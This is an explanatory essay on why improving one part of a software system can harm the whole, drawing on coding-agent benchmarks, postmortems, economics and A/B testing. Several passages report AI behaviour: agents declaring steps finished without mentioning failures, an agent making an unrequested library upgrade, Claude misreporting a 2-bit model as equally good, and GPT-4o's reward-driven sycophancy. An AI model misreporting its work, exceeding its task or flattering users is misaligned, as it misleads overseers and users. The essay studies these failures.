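| March 3, March 1, March 2 | March 1, March 2, March 3 |
| A purchase, then a refund, both on March 5 | The purchase, then the refund |
| March 4, then an order with no date | The order with no date, then March 4 |
| None | None |

The refund test would have prevented the muddled invoices. The missing-date test preserves a quirk that nobody would have thought to put in a contract. Suppose the programmer now writes a faster function and releases it after all four tests pass. At the end of the month, the customers' statements list their orders in the wrong sequence.

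The old function sorted the list it received and returned that same list. The new function returns a sorted copy and leaves the original alone. The code for the monthly statements calls the function, ignores what it returns, and prints the original list, which the old function would have sorted. The tests recorded what the function returned but not what it did to the list it received.

One extra line in each test would have caught this, but the programmer had no reason to add it unless she suspected that the original list mattered. She would have suspected this if she had read the old function carefully. Even with tests available, it is worth reading a part before replacing it, because reading it helps show what the tests should record. She could also have compared a printed statement with last month's, knowing nothing about the function except that the statements use it.

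Some dependencies don't exist yet when a programmer makes a change. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a coding agent, an AI system that reads, edits and runs code, had to make a scheduling library written for Python 2 work under Python 3, which lacks the xrange function. The library's developers had solved this by defining xrange once for the whole module. The agent rewrote only the lines that its task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. The developers later added code that used xrange in other places, and 8 out of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version, in code unrelated to the task at hand.

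Both versions behaved correctly at the time, so no record of the library's behavior could have revealed the difference. The agent had missed that the change was meant to make the entire module work under Python 3, so the case supports Naur. In an ordinary project, though, the damage would probably have been small, because whoever added the later code to the agent's version would have seen the error the first time they ran it.

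### What coding agents can fix

Coding agents are a hard test of the first answer. An agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a large codebase it searches for files that seem relevant, then reads and edits them. It often starts each task with no memory of the previous one. If every useful change required a theory that comes only from years of work on a program, agents would be nearly useless in large programs.

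According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged as of May that year. In April, Claude delivered over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API, the interface through which other programs use its models, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people find it hard to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. The fall in errors shows that the fixes worked, but not whether they left the surrounding code easier or harder to change, which was Naur's concern.

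In another case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Claude could find the cause without first working out how the whole training system behaved because it could test the settings separately, much as Simon's burglar could set the dials of the faulty safe one by one.

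Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change to its code. When the company applied this review to old changes, Claude spotted about one in three of the bugs that had led to earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. Skilled engineers had written that code and missed those bugs, so close reading of a change is worthwhile. But about two thirds of the bugs would still have reached users, and some of these may have been like the fault in the monthly statements, where the new function looks correct and the problem is visible only in the code that calls it.

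### Regressions over a long series of changes

Naur's compiler decayed over ten years. That kind of damage is hard to detect from a single successful fix, so several 2026 benchmarks have agents make a series of changes to the same program.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the 100 tasks in *SWE-CI* from the histories of real Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project and aims for a later one, on average 233 days and 71 saved changes ahead. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent edits the code to meet them, and the cycle repeats up to twenty times. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression, while two Claude Opus models managed more than half. The agents were not allowed to run tests themselves, so they lacked the main safeguard in Feathers's procedure. Every company's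 newer models scored higher than its older ones, so these figures probably understate what agents could do by the end of the year.

In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), by Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, agents write programs from scratch and then repeatedly extend them. The 36 problems have 196 stages in total, and each stage reruns the tests from all earlier ones. GPT 5.5, the best of 15 models, passed every test at 14.8 percent of the stages, or 28.1 percent without the tests from earlier stages. In 77 percent of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. Something similar happened to Naur's compiler, but much more slowly. Human-written projects showed the same tendency less often and more mildly. Instructions to write clean code made the agents' initial code better but didn't slow the decline.

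The newest of these benchmarks is *Multi-step SWE* (2026), by Zeng, Liu and Lin. It has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, and each step is a request that would take an agent up to four hours. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8 percent of the steps but completed every step of a task in only 18.5 percent of its attempts. There were 38 tasks that no model completed.

If each step had an independent 56.8 percent chance of success, an agent would complete an eight-step task only about 1 percent of the time, so successes and failures clearly cluster. Across all models, agents passed 70.2 percent of the steps that followed a success and 14.1 percent of those that followed a failure. This could be because early mistakes spoil later work, or because some tasks are harder than others from beginning to end.

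The type of change also made a large difference. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45.8 percent of the tasks that involved making existing code faster without changing its output, as the programmer did with the sorting function. It completed 1.3 percent of the tasks that involved taking a program through successive versions of a standard, changing its behavior each time. This fits the idea that changing how a part works inside takes less understanding than changing what it does, but the comparison is rough because the second group of tasks also required building the program from scratch.

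Zeng and colleagues found that agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. A test based on an agent's misreading of the requirements will confirm that misreading. In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported finishing and mentioned no problem. In successful runs, agents more often compared the program with something independent. In one task, an agent upgraded a software library without being asked, which changed how an old web application handled two requests. Another agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, which was in effect a characterization test. It noticed the difference and undid the upgrade.

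Agents might struggle with their own earlier work because their code is badly organized and hard to build on, as Naur would expect, or because it contains unfixed faults. The evidence so far does not show which. Pan and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish the two explanations. They took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and ran each later task twice with the same agent, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the code the agent had produced in the earlier tasks. The table shows how often agents completed the new task with all earlier tests still passing.

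| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs of runs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Part of the gap in the first row arises automatically, because a test that was already failing counts against the agent unless it repairs the fault. But agents also completed the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often in these cases. Where the earlier tests passed, agents did about as well starting from their own code as from the developers' code. The harm came mainly from unrepaired broken behavior, and there was no sign in the experiment that the agents' code was otherwise harder to build on.

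This favors the view that contracts and tests are enough, at least over three changes all made by the same agent. The agents couldn't see the tests used to judge their work, so a team that reruns its old tests after every change should do better. The projects were also small, with a median of about 1,700 lines. An agent could have read most of them in full, so limits on how much an agent can read don't explain all of the regressions.

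### Whether teams can still change code they did not write

When agents write most of the code, the people responsible for it may understand less and less of it. Some researchers call the result *cognitive debt*. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines this as the gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand for its present or future work. A team can therefore lack an understanding of most of its program without being in debt, as long as it knows what it needs for the changes it will have to make.

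In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Margaret-Anne Storey describes a team of students building a software product in a university course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but Storey, who taught the course, found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. She uses a relaxed version of Naur's idea of a theory, in which no single person has to understand the whole system if the team as a whole understands enough to change it safely. She also worries about reasons that nobody wrote down. For instance, a characterization test can show that undated orders come first, but not whether anyone wanted them to.

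It is hard to know how much to conclude from one struggling team, especially as its code may well have been messy too. A more optimistic view is that agents will maintain the code that agents write, so people won't need to understand it. Many Anthropic employees believe that Claude's code is now about as easy to understand and build on as their own, though some disagree. But people there can no longer review code as fast as Claude produces it. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

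Experiments have measured some of this loss. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small programming problems each. Each participant solved one alone, solved another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The experimenters then planted faults in both solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third problem, and asked the participants to find them.

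| Code | Faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People understood code they had written with AI less well than code they had written alone, but much better than a stranger's. Writing the code took about 14 and a half minutes with AI and almost 25 without it, while searching for faults took only half a minute longer in the code written with AI. On these figures, the AI was worth using. However, each problem involved a single short method, and participants looked for the faults in the same session. The result could be very different for a large program a year later, and some participants expected the gap to widen as programs grow. Those who had relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the problem understood their code significantly less.

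*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) comes closer to the question of changing code later. In it, 54 computer science students built a website, either with an agent that edited their code directly or with a chatbot that left them to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent built more accurate websites but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend their website without the agent, the students who had used it could still change their code, but they lost most of their lead over the others.

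Other results are mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, and those with AI help scored lower on a quiz afterwards. They also cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in understanding overall, although participants who let the AI direct the work struggled once they had to work without it. These experiments all tested individuals on small or recent pieces of work, so they can't show whether a company's team could change its main product after two years of merging code from agents. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) notes that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

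Storey suggests that developers explain to each other code they didn't write, and that teams sometimes ask an agent to rebuild a feature in a different way, since this now takes little effort and may help people recover their understanding of it. Naur's advice to rewrite a dead program is also more practical now that rewriting takes less effort. But if an agent rewrote the billing program's sorting function from its contract alone, the new function would probably return a sorted copy, and the monthly statements would come out in the wrong order again.

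## How to check that a better part makes a better whole

Suppose the programmer notices and repairs the fault in the monthly statements, so that her new function does everything the old one did in a third of the time. She still can't be sure that the billing program is better at sending correct bills on time, because improving a part can leave the whole system no better, or even worse, even when the new part has no faults.

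### How much the part matters

Sometimes improving a part barely improves the whole because the part accounts for too little of it. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. The general rule, now called *Amdahl's law*, is that if a part takes up a fraction *p* of a program's running time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole program becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

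If a part that uses 20 percent of a program's running time becomes ten times faster, it then takes 2 percent of the original time. The rest still takes 80 percent, so the whole program runs 1.22 times as fast. Even if the part took no time at all, the program would run only 1.25 times as fast. The programmer achieved that 1.25 by making her function only three times faster, because it used 30 percent of the running time.

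Each further improvement to the same part also helps the whole less. After the tenfold gain, the part takes only 2.4 percent of the program's new running time, so a second tenfold gain would speed up the whole program by about 2 percent. An engineer who measured only that part would think the two improvements were equally good.

The law assumes that the parts run one after another. But the sorting and the nightly copy of the price list might run at the same time, with the invoices waiting for both. Faster sorting then stops helping once the copy takes longer. The law also covers only running time. The tax module might use 1 percent of that time, yet an error in it could make every bill wrong. If the old program always finished at four in the morning and the bills go out at eight, customers gain nothing from the faster function, although the company may spend less on computers.

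Applying the law takes very little knowledge of the whole. The programmer needs only the part's share of the running time, which she can measure without reading any other code.

### When people respond to the change

A change can also alter what people do. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's trip longer, even if the road is fast and never gets congested.

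In a standard example of *Braess's paradox*, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, because if one route were quicker, some would switch to it. Each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

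The government then builds a link from A to B that takes almost no time to drive. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Others follow, and the narrow roads fill up. Once all 4,000 drivers use the link, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. Nobody can do better by switching back, since a trip with one narrow and one wide road now takes 85 minutes. Every driver would save 15 minutes if the government closed the link.

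A small trial would not reveal this. Suppose the government first gives some drivers permits to use the link, while the others keep splitting evenly between the old routes.

| Drivers with permits | Their trip (minutes) | Everyone else's trip | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 40 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 64.95 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
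| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

Permit holders always have shorter trips than the other drivers, so a trial that compared the two groups would favor the link at every stage. But the link harms everyone who shares the narrow roads, including the drivers in the comparison group. An official who compared the average trip before and after would eventually see the problem, but not in a trial with 40 drivers, because the average falls slightly at first. The link is useful if no more than 500 drivers can use it.

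Similar things have happened in real cities. Stuttgart invested in its roads in 1969, but traffic did not improve until the city closed a section of new road. In part of Seoul, traffic sped up after the city removed an expressway. Cities change in many ways at once, so these cases are less certain than the arithmetic. The paradox also requires users who choose for themselves and slow each other down. Computer programs that each send their requests to whichever server looks fastest can meet both conditions.

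### Faults that offset each other

Suppose the billing program's tax module charges two cents too much on every order, and years ago somebody made the invoice code subtract two cents to correct the totals. A programmer who now fixes the tax module will make every bill two cents too low.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind in 1956, the *theorem of the second best*. In a simple model, an economy does as well as possible only if many conditions hold together, such as every price being equal to the cost of producing one more unit. If one of these conditions cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer best, and meeting one more of them can do harm. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) quotes Lancaster's example of an economy with a competitive industry, a monopoly that nobody can change,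 and a monopoly that the government regulates. The regulated monopoly should generally charge more than the cost of producing one more unit, although the textbook rule is to charge exactly that cost.

A simple formula shows how improving one part can make the whole worse. Let *x* and *y* be the deviations of two parts from their ideal settings, and let the total loss be *x*² + *y*² + *xy*. The loss is zero when both settings are ideal. But if *x* is stuck at 2, the loss is 3 when *y* = −1 and 4 when *y* = 0, so moving the second part to its ideal setting increases the loss. This happens because of the term *xy*, which represents the interaction between the parts. Without it, *y* = 0 would be best for any value of *x*.

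In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) calculated how large the effect can be in a model economy with three equally important goods. One good is untaxed, the second has a tax that nobody can remove, and the government can choose the tax on the third.

| Fixed tax on the second good | Best tax on the third good | Removing the third good's tax does harm if that tax is below |
|---|---|---|
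| 0% | 0% | – |
| 10% | 4.6% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 26.1% | 61% |

The fixed tax drives shoppers away from the second good and toward the other two. A moderate tax on the third good sends some of them back to the second. An official who removed a 50 percent tax on the third good would eliminate a real distortion but still leave people worse off.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that someone who knows other faults exist, but not how they interact with this one, should still follow the textbook rule. Suppose damage grows with the square of the distance from the best setting, and the best setting is equally likely to be one unit above or one unit below the textbook value. Keeping to the textbook value causes 1 unit of damage either way. Moving half a unit causes either 0.25 or 2.25, for an average of 1.25. Lipsey replied that nobody starts from the textbook value. By the same arithmetic,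 an official who doesn't know in which direction the best setting lies should leave a tax where it is now. He also doubted that damage keeps accelerating, since even an enormous tax on peanuts can't destroy an entire economy's welfare. He concluded that no general rule favors either the textbook value or the status quo, and that the decision requires specific knowledge of the market and its relations with other markets.

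In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007), Lipsey agreed that the problem of second best, in which fixing one part of an economy can make the whole worse, disappears where two parts don't affect each other, but he knew of few, if any, proven cases. He still thought piecemeal improvement possible when the goal is narrow and the result measurable, as with cutting a pollutant by a set amount at the lowest cost. He was more skeptical of the economist Arnold Harberger's shortcut of examining only the activities that are already significantly distorted and that the new policy would affect. Lipsey thought that nearly every activity is distorted, and that nobody had shown how many of them a typical policy affects.

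Harberger's shortcut may work better in software, where a dependency matrix at least gives a first list of the modules a change could reach. The theorem is about mathematical conditions, and *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that it can be extended to many subjects besides economics. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular program has offsetting faults.

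Fixing one part of a program can expose a fault in another. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why some of its Claude models gave worse answers in August and early September 2025. To write text, Claude calculates a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. On one type of chip, steps of this calculation used different levels of numerical precision, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, and that method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The engineers eventually replaced it with an exact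 method that was slightly less efficient.

An unrelated change made a second fault from the same weeks worse. Starting on August 5, Anthropic's system wrongly sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how the system spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent more of them to the wrong servers. Two days later, in the worst hour, the fault affected 16 percent of requests for the model.

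### A measure that misses the purpose

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company worried about the effect on users' mental health.

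An update of this kind typically combines many small changes to training that staff first test separately. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, several *reward signals* score them, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

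This signal made sense because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 7, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If only the main signal counts, training favors the frank reply. If the ratings count for a fifth of the total, the frank reply gets 7.2 points and the flattering one 7.4, so training now favors flattery, even though the main signal is no worse and nobody told the model to flatter anyone.

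The company had several chances to catch the problem. Its *offline evaluations*, sets of test questions that staff run before release, generally looked good, as did the *A/B test*, in which a small number of users tried the new model and the company compared their responses with those of other users. But none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems. Expert testers also talked to the model. They hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy specifically, and some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style, but some said its behavior "felt" slightly off.

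Despite those impressions, OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

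User approval is a better measure of whether a chatbot serves its purpose than a function's speed is for a billing program. It was still the wrong thing to rely on, because people can enjoy replies that are bad for them. The testers' vague unease contained information that the numbers lacked. But a company that blocked every release because somebody felt uneasy would release very little, so it is more useful to find out what caused the unease. A few hundred conversations in which users described bad plans might have been enough to do that.

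The outcome is better established than its cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had evidence that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but no evidence that it did so broadly. Establishing the cause would require training versions of the model that each leave out one change, because the effects of changes tested separately don't necessarily add up to their combined effect.

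Engineers at Anthropic did something similar a year later with instructions, which are much easier to remove than training changes. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how they told Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to keep its final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more, and to write at most 25 words between actions. Several weeks of testing showed no regressions. After users complained about Claude Code's quality, the engineers removed its instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for two different models, and the engineers withdrew the word limits four days after releasing them. A single drop among many evaluations could be chance, but that is less likely when two models show the same drop.

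The company had made a different kind of mistake in March, when it reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default. Its tests had correctly shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but the company misjudged how much each of these mattered to users. Users cared more about the results, and the company reversed the change a month later.

### Outages and hurried patches

In November 2026, outages disrupted Microsoft 365, flights across the United States, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency within about a week. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes what each organization said about the causes. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that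 a cyberattack had caused them.

Microsoft's case is the best documented. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) traces the defect to an update made about four months earlier. Microsoft (2026) later explained in its incident report that three ordinary conditions had coincided: maintenance had reduced the available capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the servers that handle email, and North American use was at its peak. The servers could normally have coped with all three, but under that load the defect made them stop responding. A test of the update in July could have passed because the servers weren't busy enough to trigger the defect.

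AI's role is less clear. AI tools had helped find serious security holes in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and organizations were hurrying to install *patches*, small updates that close such holes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said systems at the NSA had failed to come back up after this patching. The NSA said only that its network went down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true, since an agency might install patches during scheduled maintenance, but the link to AI depends on Clayton's account. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also report that the work on PHP led to some limited outages elsewhere.

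A security patch clearly improves one part of a system, but the people installing it may have little time to check its effects on everything else. Waiting is also risky, because attackers can use the hole in the meantime. An organization that can restore its systems quickly can much more safely install the patch before checking it fully.

### How hidden faults add up

A small chance of damage matters more when someone makes many changes. Suppose each change has a 1 percent chance of causing damage that nobody notices. The chance that at least one of 100 changes causes such damage is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If checks catch nine in ten of these faults before release, the chance falls to 0.1 percent per change and about 10 percent over 100 changes.

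| Number of changes | At least one hidden fault, without checks | With checks that catch nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The checks allow ten times as many changes for the same total risk, so if coding agents then lead to ten times as many changes being released, the risk will be as high as it was before the checks.

These figures assume that faults are *independent*, meaning that a fault in one change doesn't affect the chance of a fault in another. Real faults often cluster. If an engineer makes changes in batches of ten, and a misunderstanding spoils either the whole batch or none of it, the chance of any fault in 100 changes drops from 63 to 10 percent. The expected number of faults is still one, because each spoiled batch contains ten faults.

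The calculation also leaves out faults that appear only when changes are combined. A hundred changes form 4,950 pairs. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of clashing, the chance of at least one clash is 39 percent. Testing each change separately would miss these clashes. Keeping parts well separated helps because most pairs of changes then cannot interact.

Checks aren't independent, because several can miss a fault for the same reason. If they were independent, five checks that each catch nine in ten faults would together miss only one in 100,000. In March 2026, engineers at Anthropic made a change that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, tests of small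 pieces of code, tests of the whole product, and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, so any check that never resumed such a session would have missed it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce.

When the engineers later asked Claude Opus 4.7 to review the faulty change with all the relevant code available, it found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. A new check is most useful when it uses information the earlier checks lacked. For the billing program, a reviewer who compares printed bills with last month's would probably help more than a fourth person reading the sorting function.

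### Checking the whole system

The programmer therefore needs to measure how well the whole system works. She could count the bills that go out on time and match an independent calculation, and track how many customers complain. These measures include effects that reach the bills through connections she doesn't know about. Whatever is being measured should also have no control over the measure, which is harder to arrange when a system can modify itself.

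Whole-system measures are often too noisy to show small harms. Suppose a team tests a model on 500 questions, of which it normally answers 80 percent correctly. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points. Anthropic's system at first misrouted 0.8 percent of requests. If a fault ruined that share of all answers, the expected score would fall by only 0.64 points. The team would need to test each version on about 31,000 questions for that drop to be twice the typical chance difference between their scores. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes had helped to hide the faults. Its remedies included more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of the systems customers use, where a fault can appear long after a release.

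Gradual release limits how many people a fault can harm before somebody notices. The programmer might use the new function for 1,000 customers, then for 30,000, and then for everyone. If the function gets one bill in 10,000 wrong, there is a 10 percent chance that the first group receives a bad bill and a 95 percent chance that the second does. Each stage also has to last long enough for faults to appear. The monthly statements would look fine until the end of the month, and the defect at Microsoft did not cause an outage until November. After its problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised that any change that might make Claude's answers worse would go through a *soak period*, in which it runs for a while before wider release. As with the new road, a change can help at a small scale and do harm once everyone uses it, so the programmer should keep measuring the whole system after the last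 stage.

She also needs a way to undo the change. OpenAI could withdraw its update because it still had the previous model, but this took a day, partly because staff wanted to avoid causing new problems. Undoing a change gets harder as other people build on it. If a colleague has started to rely on the new function's speed, restoring the old one may itself cause a regression. Similarly, a company can't recall a bill that a customer has already paid.

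For changes like that, the programmer can run the old and new versions on the same orders for a month, send out only the old version's bills, and compare the two sets. The comparison would reveal the misplaced refunds and the unsorted statements before any customer saw them. But if she runs the new version each morning, after the nightly work is done, she will miss the problem with yesterday's prices, because the new price list will already be in place.

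## Improving by trial when nobody can predict the result

Running two versions of the billing program side by side lets the programmer check a change she has already chosen, and it can also help her choose one. If she has forty ideas for speeding up the program and can't tell which will work, she can try each one, measure the result, and keep only the changes that help, even if she doesn't know why they work.

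Trial and error can replace understanding only when each trial takes little time and effort, because most trials will fail. The measure of success also has to be trustworthy, because she uses nothing else to decide which changes to keep. She also has to be able to undo the damage from a bad trial, so she tests on copies of old orders and not on bills that customers will pay.

### Experiments on websites

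Websites are unusually well suited to improvement by trial. A company can show a new page to some visitors at random, count what they buy, and switch back within minutes. Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's work on such A/B tests, reported with colleagues in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no significant difference, and the rest made that measure worse. Kohavi later put the success rate at 10 to 20 percent for the search engine Bing, which years of testing had already refined. Somebody had thought each of these ideas worth building, so people who knew the products well were poor at predicting what would help.

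They also missed good ideas. In 2012 a Bing employee suggested a longer headline for ads, but managers gave the idea low priority and it waited more than six months. An engineer then tested it because the code was easy to write. The change raised revenue by 12 percent, or over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

If one idea in ten works, a team needs ten trials on average to find an improvement, which is practical if a trial takes a day but not if it takes a year. Large websites therefore run hundreds of tests at once, with each visitor in many of them. This could go wrong if the changes interfere. For example, if one test turns an ad's text red and another turns its background red, visitors who get both changes can't read the ad.

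Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* describes a search for interactions between tests in four products, each with hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. For every metric and every pair of tests running on a given day, the company checked whether the effect of one test depended on which version of the other a user saw. This took hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so the company corrected for the many that would look like interactions by chance. Three products showed no interactions. In the fourth, about 1 comparison in 50,000 showed one, but no change clearly helped one group and clearly harmed the other.

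This is good evidence that people can improve a mature website one piece at a time. Microsoft acknowledges, though, that the method could have missed small interactions, such as a change having a 10 percent effect in one group and an 11 percent effect in the other. Such a small difference hardly matters when deciding whether to keep a single change, but it could matter when predicting the total effect of a hundred changes.

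### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, in which a coding agent does this kind of trial and error. The agent tries to improve a program that trains a small language model. It may edit only one file, which contains the model's design and the training procedure, and it cannot change the code that prepares the data and scores the model.

In each round, the agent looks at the record of earlier experiments, picks a change and edits the file. The program then trains a model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it did not see in training. The agent keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise restores the old file and tries something else. According to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (Schmid, 2026), this allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

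The five-minute limit keeps the trials short and makes their results comparable. If the agent doubles the size of the model, each training step takes longer, so the model learns from less text in the time allowed. The agent therefore can't get a better score just by using more computing. Locking the scoring code stops it from raising the score by making the test easier, and saving every version means a failed experiment wastes only a few minutes.

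Karpathy tried this on his own training code, which he had already tuned carefully. In about two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes worth keeping. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The agent had experimented on a model with 12 layers, and the changes also worked on one with 24.

Some of the changes corrected oversights. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weight earlier words by their relevance to predicting the next one. Karpathy had left out a multiplier, which made his model spread its attention too widely. Other changes improved the values of existing settings.

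Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports a complaint that Karpathy had only rediscovered AutoML, a family of automated searches that AI companies had used for years. Those searches mostly try random variations or imitate evolution. Karpathy replied that they were far weaker than his agent, which can write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. If he is right, understanding still improves the guesses in a search by trial. But nobody had to know in advance which 20 of the 700 guesses would succeed.

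The training program had only 630 lines, and those for leading AI models are vastly larger. Karpathy thinks extending the method to them is "just engineering". Willison (2026) describes how Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, has already used a similar loop on a larger piece of ordinary software. The software, Liquid, fills in web page templates, and hundreds of people had worked on it over twenty years. About 120 experiments made it 53 percent faster on a benchmark. One change stored the text of the numbers 0 to 999 instead of creating it again each time. Liquid had 974 tests to catch changes that broke something.

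Less thorough checks can miss a bad change. In another project that Willison describes, Dan Woods had Claude run 90 experiments to make a very large language model work on a laptop. Claude reported that the model's answers were just as good when most of its weights used 2 bits of memory each instead of 4. Woods later found that the 2-bit version could no longer call tools properly, and he went back to 4 bits.

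### Changes that only look like improvements

Training a model involves some randomness, so the same program can get a slightly different score each time. If all 700 of the agent's changes had been useless, and each had a 5 percent chance of looking good, the agent would still have kept about 35. That is more than it did keep, so the number kept is no evidence that any of them helped. The later test on a larger model is much better evidence, but it shows only that the changes helped as a group. They saved an average of about 0.6 percent each, and a few could have been useless or slightly harmful.

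Retesting removes most false gains. In the table, 20 of the 700 changes are assumed to be real improvements with an 80 percent chance of passing each test, and the other 680 are assumed to be useless, with a 5 percent chance.

| | Real improvements left | Useless changes left |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20 | 680 |
| After one test | 16 | 34 |
| After two tests | 12.8 | 1.7 |
| After three tests | 10.2 | 0.1 |

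Two thirds of the changes that pass the first test are useless. The second test takes only 50 runs, or a little over four hours at autoresearch's speed, and nearly nine in ten of the changes that pass it are real improvements. Each test also rejects some real improvements. Averaging several runs of the same change reduces this loss by making small gains easier to distinguish from noise.

Even a real improvement tends to look bigger than it is in the test that selects it, since changes with lucky scores are more likely to pass. A company that adds up the gains from its forty winning tests will probably overestimate the total improvement. A lucky score can also cause later improvements to be rejected. If a loop compares every new run with the best score so far, one lucky score makes the standard too high, and small but real improvements then fail. Rerunning the current version now and then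 would correct this.

The loop also uses the same test data hundreds of times, so it can select changes that happen to suit that data. Repeating the test won't reveal this. Schmid advises keeping separate test data that the agent never touches.

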